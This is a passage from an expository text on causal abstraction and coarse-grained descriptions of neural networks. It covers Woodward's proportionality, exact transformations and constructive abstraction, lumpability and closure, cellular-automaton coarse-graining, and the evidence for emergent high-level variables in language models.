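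Whether conditional irrelevance holds also depends on which effect is considered. Swapping one realisation of the same high-level value for another might leave a language model's top answer unchanged but slightly alter the probability it assigns to that answer. The choice of realisation would then be conditionally irrelevant to the answer but not to its probability.

### Which variables, and compared with what?

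*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that proportionality can't explain why high-level explanations are better. The red explanation seems better only because of an unstated choice of contrast. Suppose the variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, a greenish blue. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect. This variable satisfies Woodward's definition of proportionality at the time just as well as "red or not red" does. We can always build such a variable by pairing the exact state that occurred with another exact state that would have had a different effect.

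An obvious repair is to require the cause variable to cover all the ways the effect could come about. This rules out scarlet versus cyan, but Franklin-Hall argues that it goes too far. If the pigeon also pecks when someone gives her food, tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum, the best cause becomes "red target or food or tickling or stimulation". An ecologist could no longer explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in foxes, because the ideal cause would also have to include floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes.

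Franklin-Hall also considers preferring causal relationships that hold across many background conditions. That fails too, because someone can write the necessary conditions into the variable itself. In a neural network, the equivalent would be a variable defined as "any internal state that leads to the answer yes". It would predict that answer perfectly without explaining how the network reached it.

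Woodward accepts that his earlier definition failed and replaces it with a comparative one, under which we should prefer, other things being equal, the causal claim that shows more fully how the effect depends on its causes. The contrast between red and not red is better than the contrast between scarlet and cyan because it also covers crimson, green and every other colour. He answers the problem of lumped-together causes by distinguishing variables from their values. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon whatever the colour of the target, and can blindfold her without affecting her response to tickling. Colour and tickling should therefore be separate variables, and a model that merges them can't represent the effect of the blindfold.

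This reply deals with the pigeon's long list of causes but does not show that high-level explanations are better than low-level ones. Woodward concedes that a variable for every exact shade, with a rule listing which shades produce a peck, would capture the dependence as fully as "red". He claims only that the high-level explanation is no worse. He also restricts the comparison to explanations that someone can produce, and accepts that the choice of effect reflects the investigator's interests.

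However, Franklin-Hall's objection does little to help Kim. Franklin-Hall agrees that high-level features count as causes on the interventionist account, and disputes only whether proportionality can identify the best explanation. A causal claim about "the first pair matches" can therefore be true even if philosophers never agree on a rule for choosing variables. Researchers still face the problem of choosing them, because a network has vastly more possible variables than a pigeon's target has colours.

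Whether a high-level claim is true of a given network depends on how that network behaves. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who say that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks because events at very different scales are largely separate in nature. If small details always mattered, they write, we would have "model chaos". The reply to Kim does not guarantee that training creates a similar separation inside a language model.

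There are also intermediate cases. Woodward thinks that facts about neurons probably still affect much human behaviour even after we fix every psychological variable, so the best explanations would combine the two levels. Similarly, a high-level variable in a language model might account for most of an answer, while the exact values of a few units still affect it.

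## When is a high-level causal model exact?

A high-level variable can replace the units that realise it only if the details it ignores don't affect anything later. Causality researchers have expressed this idea as an equation. A high-level model that satisfies the equation is exact, meaning that it correctly predicts the result of every intervention it covers. The definition has several versions because researchers found absurd pairs of models that satisfied the early ones.

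### Intervene then summarise, or summarise then intervene

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the basic relation and called it an exact transformation. It uses two functions. One, written τ (tau), turns a complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. The other, ω (omega), turns an intervention on the low-level model into an intervention on the high-level model. Let L_i be the low-level model L after an intervention i, and let Run(L_i) be the state that results when it runs. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

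τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

A high-level causal model is exact when two procedures lead to the same high-level state. In the first, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and summarises the final state. In the second, they translate the intervention into the high-level model's terms, apply it to that model and run it. Giving the network an input also counts as an intervention, since it sets the input variables, so the condition covers ordinary runs as well as experiments.

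Rubenstein and colleagues wrote the definition for systems with random influences, where each side of the equation is a probability distribution. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate it with an election. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can show either, both or neither of two advertisements. Everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model replaces the 99 votes with three group totals and records only who won. Simulating every voter and adding up the votes gives the same probabilities as predicting the totals directly.

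The allowed interventions in this example are choices of advertisement. If the analyst also had to allow forcing voter number 3 to vote yes, the definition would not be satisfied, because that intervention has no obvious counterpart in a model that contains only totals.

Two rules restrict ω. First, every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that someone could actually carry it out. Second, if someone adds a further change to a low-level intervention, the corresponding high-level intervention must keep everything it had already set. Rubenstein and colleagues show why the second rule matters with an example of two variables that sum to zero when nobody intervenes. Without that rule, leaving the low-level system alone could correspond to forcing the sum to zero in the high-level model, while intervening on one of the variables could correspond to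 leaving the high-level model alone.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a result about averages that applies to a simple kind of network layer. Suppose n units feed m units through weights alone, without ReLU. Let A_ij be the weight from unit j in the first layer to unit i in the second, and let W_j be the activation of unit j. If the weights leaving each first-layer unit add up to the same total, s, then the average of the second layer is

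(1/m) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij W_j = (s/m) Σ_j W_j = (sn/m) × (average of the first layer).

A model whose only two variables are the layers' averages is exact without representing the individual weights, even though two layers of 4,096 units have 16,777,216 weights between them. This holds only for interventions that set a whole layer at once. If someone fixes a single unit, the layer's average still varies with the other 4,095, so no intervention on the average corresponds to the change.

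### Unrelated models that pass the test

Beckers and Halpern found that unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. This is true of any two models that each have only one possible input and run without interventions. The equation holds if τ maps every state of one model to the only state that the other ever reaches, and a similar map makes it hold in the opposite direction. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a subtler case, in which the equation still holds after the high-level model loses one of its causal links.

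One fix is to require the two models to match under every probability distribution over the inputs. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to requiring a match on each individual input, which is how researchers already compare a deterministic network with a high-level model.

That is still not enough if people can choose ω freely. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two variables are independent in another. In the first model, the only allowed interventions set X₁. In the second, the only allowed interventions set both variables to the same value. Every allowed intervention leaves the two variables equal, so the models match even though only the first has a causal link between them.

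Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states compatible with the low-level intervention onto exactly the states compatible with the high-level one. In the copying example, τ leaves every state unchanged, so setting X₁ in one model has to correspond to setting X₁ in the other, which rules out the false match. They also require τ to reach every high-level state, so that the high-level model can't contain possibilities the low-level model lacks. They call the result a τ-abstraction.

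A *strong* abstraction has a low-level counterpart for every possible high-level intervention. Even a simple model can fail this condition. Suppose a high-level model of a 100 × 100 grid of black or white pixels counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. Each count runs from 0 to 5,000, but the two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. No setting of the pixels makes the upper count 5,000 and the left count 0, for example, so the abstraction is not strong.

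Constructive abstraction avoids such overlaps by giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. If z₁ to zₙ are the values of the groups, then

τ(v) = (τ₁(z₁), τ₂(z₂), …, τₙ(zₙ)),

and any low-level variable outside the groups is unmapped. Beckers and Halpern expect this version to be the most useful in practice. It suits interpretability research well, because researchers want to know which part of a network stands for a variable and to change that part without changing the others.

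Researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation. Lorenz and Tull (2026) show in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that a single consistency equation underlies exact transformations, constructive abstractions and abstractions based on interchange interventions. They also propose a stricter relation that requires every rule in the high-level model to correspond to a definite arrangement of low-level components. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

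### The equality network, layer by layer

The thirteen-unit equality network is small enough that we can check a constructive abstraction by hand. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) shows that any alignment breaks down into three steps: dropping the unmapped variables, merging each group of units into one variable, and merging values that are equivalent in the high-level model. For this network, we drop the second hidden layer, merge the first hidden layer's four units into two pairs, and treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "different".

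The high-level model can leave out the second hidden layer and stay exact because the comparison includes no interventions on that layer. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that leaving out variables nobody intervenes on preserves exactness. If someone set a unit in that layer to 100, the output could change, and nothing in the high-level model would correspond to that intervention.

As before, let a be the sum of the two first-pair units and b the sum of the two second-pair units. The four units of the second hidden layer compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and applies ReLU. An output of 0 means true and a positive output means false.

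| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | High-level answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | true |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | true |
| (1, 1, 0, 0), with second-pair units from (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | false |

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues print the last two weights of the example as +0.99. That must be a misprint, because with those weights the network would output 1.98 on (1, 0, 1, 0), which wrongly means false. The corresponding formula in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus sign.

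The last row is an interchange intervention, for which we can work out both sides of the equation. If we intervene on the network first, its final state has first-pair units (0, 0), second-pair units (1, 0) and output 0.01, which the alignment map takes to "same, different, false". If we translate the intervention first, we run the high-level model on (1, 1, 0, 0) with its second-pair variable set to "different". Its first-pair variable is "same", so the answer is false and the high-level state is the same as before.

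We can tell that the high-level model is exact for inputs of 0s and 1s without trying every interchange intervention. The output depends only on a and b, and an interchange can only set each of them to 0 or 1, so there are four possible combinations. The high-level model is right in all four. This argument works because we know how the network computes its answer; otherwise, researchers have to run the interventions.

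### Exact on which inputs?

In the earlier test of conditional irrelevance, the network stopped matching the high-level model when one pair's units were set to 0.001 and 0. An ordinary input can also cause a mismatch if we allow numbers other than 0 and 1. On (1, 0, 0.001, 0), the two numbers in each pair differ, so the high-level model gives true, but the network again outputs about 0.008, which means false.

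If both pairs differ, the network gives the right answer only when |a − b| ≤ 0.99(a + b). If a is larger, this simplifies to 0.01a ≤ 1.99b, or a ≤ 199b. The network therefore gives the wrong answer whenever one pair's gap is more than 199 times the other's. Changing the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the limit to 1,999, but no choice of weight removes it.

A bigger network would not solve the problem either, because no ReLU network can perform the equality task correctly for all real numbers. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its inputs, and a cutoff turns that output into true or false. If outputs exactly at the cutoff count as true, the network fails when the first pair's gap stays at 1 and the second pair's gap shrinks to zero. The correct answer is true until the second gap reaches zero, where it becomes false, but a continuous output that stays on the true side as the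 gap shrinks can't be on the false side when the gap reaches zero. If outputs at the cutoff count as false, the network fails when the second pair is equal and the first pair's gap shrinks to zero, because the answer should change from false to true when the gap reaches zero.

The thirteen-unit network still has an exact high-level model on those inputs, but it is a more detailed one. Its two intermediate variables are the gaps a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|, and it outputs true if |a − b| ≤ 0.99(a + b). This model matches the network on every input, including those where the network gets the task wrong. A model that uses only "same" and "different" is simpler, but it is exact on fewer inputs.

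We must also state the range of interventions over which the model is exact. Suppose we set the two first-pair units to (5, 5) while the second-pair units are (1, 0). The alignment map labels a pair "same" when its two units are equal, so it labels the first pair "same", and the high-level model outputs false. But a is now 10 and b is 1, so the network outputs ReLU(9 − 10.89) = 0, which means true.

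No input could produce (5, 5), because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues leave the alignment map undefined for values that no input produces. Beckers and Halpern's definition requires a map that covers every value. For this network, we could also change the map so that a pair counts as "same" only when both units are 0. Then (5, 5) counts as "different", and the high-level model correctly gives true. The old and new maps agree on every value that an input can produce, so no experiment limited to those values could determine which to use.

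Interchange interventions only copy values that occurred on some input, so even a perfect result in these tests does not show that the high-level model will correctly predict the effect of adding an artificial pattern to a network's activations.

Anyone who claims that a model is exact "on all inputs" therefore needs to specify which inputs. For a language model, the natural choice is all sequences of tokens from its fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't be arbitrarily close together as real numbers can, so a language model could in principle compare them without error. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Testing a sample can't establish that a model is exact on all of them, so the claim needs a proof, like the argument from four combinations.

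### When a variable is spread across units

Constructive abstraction assumes that each high-level variable has its own group of units. Trained networks often mix several variables in the same units. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example, a model that computes whether two bits, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its middle layer has two units, which hold the two bits rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

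The output reverses the rotation and checks whether x₁ + x₂ = 2. No information is missing, but neither unit stands for either bit.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and we want to change the first bit to 1. We might copy y₁ from a run on (1, 1), which raises y₁ from 0.34 to 1.28 and leaves y₂ at 0.94. The sum used to calculate the output is then about 2.20 instead of 2, so the output remains 0, while the high-level model predicts 1. To get the right result, we have to rotate the two values back, set the first bit to 1, and rotate again, which changes y₁ to 1.28 and y₂ to 0.60.

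Geiger and colleagues call an invertible change of variables like this one a translation. If T is the translation and F gives the new value of every variable in the low-level model, the translated model uses

F*(v*) = T(F(T⁻¹(v*))).

The translated model T(L) converts the new variables back to the old ones, applies the original functions of L and converts the result to the new variables. A translation keeps every detail, so it is always an exact transformation. Geiger and colleagues call H an *abstraction-under-translation* of L if H is a constructive abstraction of T(L) for some translation T in an agreed class. In their view, this is what it means for a system to implement an algorithm.

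The trained equality network described earlier needed this wider definition, and rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal its two pair variables. Most interpretability researchers assume that a linear change of coordinates is enough. It may not always be, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store them in a way that no linear change separates, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

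Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove that a constructive abstraction still holds after any invertible change of coordinates within its groups, followed by any reordering of compatible variables, as long as the alignment changes to match. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one constructive abstraction built on the same groups, though not necessarily all of them.

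They illustrate the problem with two bits. Suppose we replace the first bit with a new one that is 1 when the two original bits differ. Setting the original first bit to 0 now means copying the second bit into the new one, instead of setting a variable to a fixed value. Recovering the original first bit also requires both variables. The equation for an exact transformation still holds, but the abstraction is no longer constructive.

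Translations can also make a system appear to implement an algorithm that few people would recognise in it. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the equality task that computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The circuit also checks whether the first pair matches but never uses the result, and it has no variable for the second pair. A translation can create that variable by comparing the final answer with the unused result, and the three-gate model then fits exactly. But setting the first-pair variable to "same" requires replacing the function that computes the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair.

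Geiger and colleagues ask whether we should say that this circuit implements the three-gate algorithm. The answer depends on which translations we allow, and if we allow all of them, an exact match may mean very little.

### One total, two effects

A high-level variable can also fail because it groups values that have different effects. Doctors once treated total cholesterol, which is mostly the sum of LDL and HDL, as a cause of heart disease. On the account Rubenstein and colleagues use, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it. Two diets could therefore raise a patient's total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on that risk. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found a reduction.

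Raising total cholesterol by 20 points has no single effect, because the effect depends on how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL. The high-level model therefore needs separate variables for LDL and HDL, and measuring the total more accurately would not remove that need.

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call the missing requirement the *abstract invariance condition*. Two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same effects on the other high-level variables. This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance. The equality network again meets the condition when its inputs are limited to 0s and 1s, but not when they can be any real numbers.

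Xia and Bareinboim point out that people often want to simplify a system even when the condition fails. In their example, one cheap insurance plan leads to approval of 90% of claims, another cheap plan to 10%, and an expensive plan to 90%. A data scientist who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive can't say what would happen if everyone had a cheap plan.

Xia and Bareinboim solve this by treating "cheap" as a random choice between the two cheap plans, in the proportions that each insurer normally sells them. They call the resulting high-level model a *projected abstraction*. One insurer sells the good plan to 80% of its cheap-plan customers and the bad one to 20%, so its approval rate under "cheap" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other insurer sells them in the opposite proportions, so its rate is 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim prove that when "cheap" is defined this way, their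 method always produces a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on every such question.

In the detailed model, the insurer affects approval only through the choice of plan. To agree with that model, the simplified one needs an extra causal arrow directly from insurer to approval, because the insurer determines what "cheap" is likely to mean. The 74% would also change if that insurer began selling more of the bad plan, even if neither plan changed.

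A researcher could treat a lossy variable in a neural network the same way, by averaging over the activations that realise each value. But the resulting model would depend on how often each realisation occurs, and therefore on the choice of prompts. Its prediction of the effect of a particular change to the network could still be badly wrong, just as 74% is a poor prediction for a customer with the bad plan.

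### Networks with an exact model by construction

Some transformers, the type of network behind language models, have an exact high-level model because someone built them from one. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns RASP programs directly into the weights of a standard transformer, with no training (*The New Compiler Stack*, 2026). It stores the program's variables in perpendicular directions so that they don't interfere (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). The program is the high-level model, and the compiler's record of where it put each variable gives the alignment map.

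Transformers compiled from programs prove that a transformer can have an exact high-level model. Researchers have assembled collections of them, including one with 86 programs and their compiled transformers.

Two compiled networks can also produce the same outputs through different computations. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two RASP programs that detect the letter *a* followed immediately by *b*. The first program checks for the pair with a single joint rule. The second checks separately whether the previous letter is *a* and whether the current letter is *b*, then combines the results. The compiled networks gave identical outputs at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters. A high-level model with separate variables for the previous and current letters describes how the second network works, but not the first.

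Tracr builds new, simplified transformers that lack several features of modern language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes a way to insert exact circuits into the weights of an already trained language model, again without further training. An inserted circuit has a known high-level description, but that description explains only the circuit, and the rest of the model is as hard to understand as before.

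The definitions of exactness depend on whether low-level states that share a high-level value have the same later effects, not on the number of parameters. This can be true in a network of any size. For example, replacing each hidden unit in the thirteen-unit equality network with 10,000 identical copies, and dividing the weights leaving each copy by 10,000, gives a larger network that computes the same outputs. It has two hidden layers of 40,000 units each, with 40,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 billion weights between them. The seven-variable high-level model is still exact for inputs of 0s and 1s, and each pair variable now corresponds to 20,000 units.

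This artificial network shows that having billions of parameters doesn't by itself rule out an exact high-level model, but it doesn't show that a trained language model has one. Size does make a high-level model harder to find and check. Whoever made the copies would know which 20,000 units belong together, but someone with only the weights would face 2^40,000 possible groups of units in each hidden layer.

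## When does a coarse-grained description run on its own?

The thirteen-unit equality network takes an input, computes an answer and stops, but other systems, such as gases, brains and language models that write one token after another, keep going. A high-level description of such a system has to predict each next high-level state from the current one, without going back to the low-level details.

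Physicists rely on descriptions like this. To predict how water flows through a pipe, an engineer needs bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, but not the position and momentum of each molecule. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe fluid dynamics as an effective theory, which predicts a system's behavior from coarse-grained variables without referring to the level below. Most ways of grouping details do not produce an effective theory.

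### A chain with four states

A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a chain has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, its next state is 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. It never leaves state 4. If we group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. Knowing which of the three states in A the chain is in would not improve a prediction of whether it will be in A or B next.

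A chain is lumpable under a grouping if the grouped process is also a Markov chain. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, take the definition from a textbook by the mathematicians Kemeny and Snell. In its strong form, the grouped process must be a Markov chain with the same probabilities wherever the original chain starts. We can check this by adding up probabilities. For any two states i and j in the same group, and for every group G,

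Σ_{k in G} P(i → k) = Σ_{k in G} P(j → k).

Now suppose that state 3 moves to state 4 with probability 0.3, and to each of states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.7/3, or about 0.233.

| Current state | Group | Chance that B comes next, without the leak | Chance that B comes next, with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 |

With the leak, the states in A no longer all have the same probability of moving to B, so knowing that the chain is in A does not determine that probability. For the same reason, total cholesterol failed as a cause of heart disease.

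The problem is easy to miss when only observing the chain. If the chain is still in A after one step, it is equally likely to be in state 1, 2 or 3, wherever in A it started. From then on, it moves from A to B with probability 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1 at every step, and the earlier sequence of As and Bs does not help to predict when. The chain is therefore weakly lumpable, which means that the grouped process is a Markov chain for at least one way of choosing the starting state. But the 0.1 probability is wrong if an experimenter puts the chain in state 1, where B cannot come next, or in state 3, where B comes next with probability 0.3.

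Splitting A to give the groups {1, 2}, {3} and {4} makes the description exact, because states 1 and 2 each move to {1, 2} with probability 2/3 and to state 3 with probability 1/3. The leak adds one state to the description, which still has fewer states than the full chain.

### Three kinds of closure

In many systems, the future depends on more of the past than the latest observation. Causal states therefore group histories instead of single states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Causal states are the coarsest summary of the past that loses no predictive information, and they form a Markov chain even when the observations do not.

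Researchers can also group together low-level histories that give the same predictions about a high-level description. In the leaky chain, predicting As and Bs requires distinguishing only {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. Rosas and colleagues use both kinds of grouping to define three ways a high-level description can be self-contained.

| Closure | Condition | Relation to lumpability |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | The description's own history predicts its future as well as the full low-level history does | Strong lumpability guarantees it |
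| Causal | The low-level distinctions that matter for the description's future are the ones its own history reveals | Equivalent to informational closure |
| Computational | Grouping the low-level causal states gives the description's causal states | Weak lumpability of the low-level causal states is enough |

*Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across several sciences, gives fluid dynamics and equilibrium thermodynamics as examples of informational closure. Its example of causal closure is software, because changing a program reliably controls a computer whatever the individual electrons are doing.

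Informational closure is slightly weaker than strong lumpability because it allows predictions from the description's past states as well as its current one. Suppose a system cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, and we group a and b as A, and c and d as B. The grouped sequence repeats AABB. The current letter alone does not determine the next one, so the grouping is not strongly lumpable, but it is informationally closed because the last two letters determine the next.

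Computational closure is weaker still. Rosas and colleagues prove that it follows from causal closure for groupings of current states, but they also give a four-state chain that has computational closure without the other two. The chain has two groups of two states. In each group, one state always leads to the first group and the other always leads to the second. The sequence of groups looks like fair coin flips, which have a single causal state, so computational closure holds trivially. But the exact current state determines the next group. A causal model therefore needs causal closure, because without it the effects of intervening on a high-level variable may depend on hidden detail. Rosas and colleagues add that their definition supports claims about interventions only if researchers observe the whole system, as they can with a neural network.

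Dynamical independence is another name for informational closure. Dynamical dependence measures how far a description falls short of it, as the number of bits by which the low-level history improves predictions of the high-level future. Suppose the leaky chain is in A, with its three states equally likely. The grouped description leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next group, and knowing the exact state reduces this to 0.294 bits on average, an improvement of about 0.175 bits. *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models* looks for a high-level description by minimizing dynamical dependence across coarse-grainings. This score is an average, however, and *Flickering Emergences* warns that a relationship between levels can hold on average but fail from moment to moment.

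### Closed descriptions can be trivial

A closed description can still be uninformative. In the four-state chain without the leak, the grouping is closed because the high-level state never changes. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that merging all of a system's states into one also passes tests of consistency between levels.

Other closed descriptions are useful, such as the number of molecules in one chamber of the Ehrenfest model, a standard model of diffusion. The model has gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules, there are 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.1 trillion, but the count in the first chamber has only 41 possible values. If the count is z, it falls by one with probability qz/40 and rises by one with probability q(40 −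 z)/40, whichever molecules are in the chamber. Knowing the full arrangement therefore wouldn't improve predictions of the count.

Rosas and colleagues also find closure in a neural network. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its n neurons, each of which is on (x = 1) or off (x = −1). If the patterns are p¹ to pᵐ, the weight between neurons i and j is w_ij = (1/n) Σ_μ p_i^μ p_j^μ. The overlap between the network's current state and pattern μ is

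z_μ = (1/n) Σ_i p_i^μ x_i,

and the input to neuron j is

h_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i = Σ_μ p_j^μ z_μ.

In a Hopfield network, the next state depends on the current state only through its overlaps with the stored patterns, because these overlaps determine the inputs that set each neuron's probability of being on. A network with 50,000 neurons has 2.5 billion weights, but if it stores five patterns, its five overlaps form a closed description of how it retrieves them.

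This is a stronger example than the enlarged equality network, which had billions of weights only because it contained many copies of each unit. Here, each neuron can play a different part in every pattern. However, the formula for the weights builds the closed description into the network, and language models are not trained with such a formula. The description also needs one variable per stored pattern, so it becomes large for a network that stores many thousands of patterns.

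### Cellular automata and irreducibility

According to the irreducibility argument, the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether such systems could still have predictable coarse-grained descriptions. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a next colour to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these elementary rules.

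Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describe the method:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Work out how each block and its two neighbours determine that block's state N steps later.
3. Choose a projection, which replaces each block with a single coarse cell and discards information.
4. Keep the projection only if blocks that look the same after projection always lead to results that look the same.

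If the fourth step succeeds, running the original automaton and then projecting gives the same result as projecting first and then running the coarse automaton. An exact transformation must meet the same requirement, except that here the only intervention is the choice of the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed no approximations.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right exchanged, black and white exchanged, or both. They suspected that a search with more computing power would find coarse-grained versions of these too, but they did not know.

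Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but it can be coarse-grained into a rule with simple behaviour. Under rule 146, a cell becomes black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if one neighbour is black while the cell itself and its other neighbour are white. Checking the cases shows that three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier, and therefore from nine black cells three steps earlier. So if we divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether each block is entirely black, a block will be black three steps later exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now. That is rule 128, under which black regions shrink at a steady rate.

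The coarse description leaves out details that strongly affect the original automaton. Replacing one block that is not all black with another such block can change the detailed pattern over a growing area, but the coarse row stays the same.

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, since it can carry out any computation that a computer can. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grain it to rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white, so a coarse description that records only whether each block has that pattern is all "no" after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this case trivial, and rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew of with proven irreducibility.

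They also coarse-grained a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other automaton, after filling in some gaps in its rule table. The coarse version has four colours and tracks three kinds of persistent structure. It is more informative than rule 0, but its cells never change.

These results are counterexamples to the general claim that an irreducible system can't have a predictable high-level description. They don't show that the features researchers care about are predictable. Researchers can choose only among the projections that work for a given system. For rule 110, whether an arbitrary computation will ever finish remains undecidable, even if some other feature is predictable.

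The high success rate may not carry over to neural networks either. With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules. When they tried random rules with as many colours as a two-cell block has states, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. The rates differ because the rule for blocks comes from applying one short rule repeatedly, which makes it highly structured. Every cell in an automaton follows the same rule, whereas training adjusts each weight in a language model separately. Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules.

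### What would closure mean for a language model?

A language model unfolds in two ways, from layer to layer as it computes one token and from token to token as it writes.

Across layers, the activations in one layer determine those in the next. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, explain that researchers can turn a process with feedback loops into a causal graph without loops by giving each variable a separate copy for every time step. A transformer's layers already have this form, but each layer has its own weights, so the high-level description may need a different alignment map and a different rule at each layer. If F_l is the function that computes layer l + 1 from layer l, and τ_l is the alignment map at layer l, closure requires a high-level rule G_l such that

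τ_{l+1}(F_l(h)) = G_l(τ_l(h))

for every set of activations h that occurs at layer l. These steps involve no randomness, so the full activations leave no uncertainty about the next layer. An exactly closed description must therefore predict its own next state without error. It can skip layers, as the high-level model of the equality network does, and predict layer 20 directly from layer 5.

A language model adds each token it generates to its input. If the model reads at most 1,000 tokens at a time and samples each new token from the probabilities it computes, the text it can read is the state of a Markov chain. A grouping of these texts is strongly lumpable if any two texts in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group.

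Even a simple grouping will usually fail this test. Suppose we group texts by whether they contain an unclosed bracket. A model is unlikely to close the bracket right after "(see", but quite likely to close it after "(see page 4". So knowing that a bracket is open doesn't determine the probability that it will close next, even if the model tracks brackets perfectly.

The bracket variable works much better if we treat each new token as an input instead of trying to predict it. The old status and the new token then determine the new status, at least when brackets are not nested. Rosas and colleagues also describe causal states this way, as the states of a machine that reads symbols one at a time. A high-level model of this kind can describe exactly how the network updates a variable, but it can't forecast a whole reply.

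*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that every transformer in a certain class has a unique smallest machine of this kind. Each state is a group of opening passages that all have the same effect on what the transformer does afterwards. The machine has a finite number of states, but this result does not guarantee that it is small enough for people to read.

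### Have researchers found such descriptions in language models?

Krakauer and colleagues argue that claims of emergence in language models need evidence of coarse-grained variables that predict a model's behaviour without reference to its weights and activations. Neither good performance nor a sudden improvement is enough. In one widely cited case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer and colleagues point out that such a jump need not reflect any reorganisation inside the network; a program, for example, may do nothing useful until someone adds its last missing line.

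Krakauer and colleagues find more promising evidence in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it seemed to represent the board internally, which would be a coarse-grained model of the game. But a later study described the same representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves. They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete.

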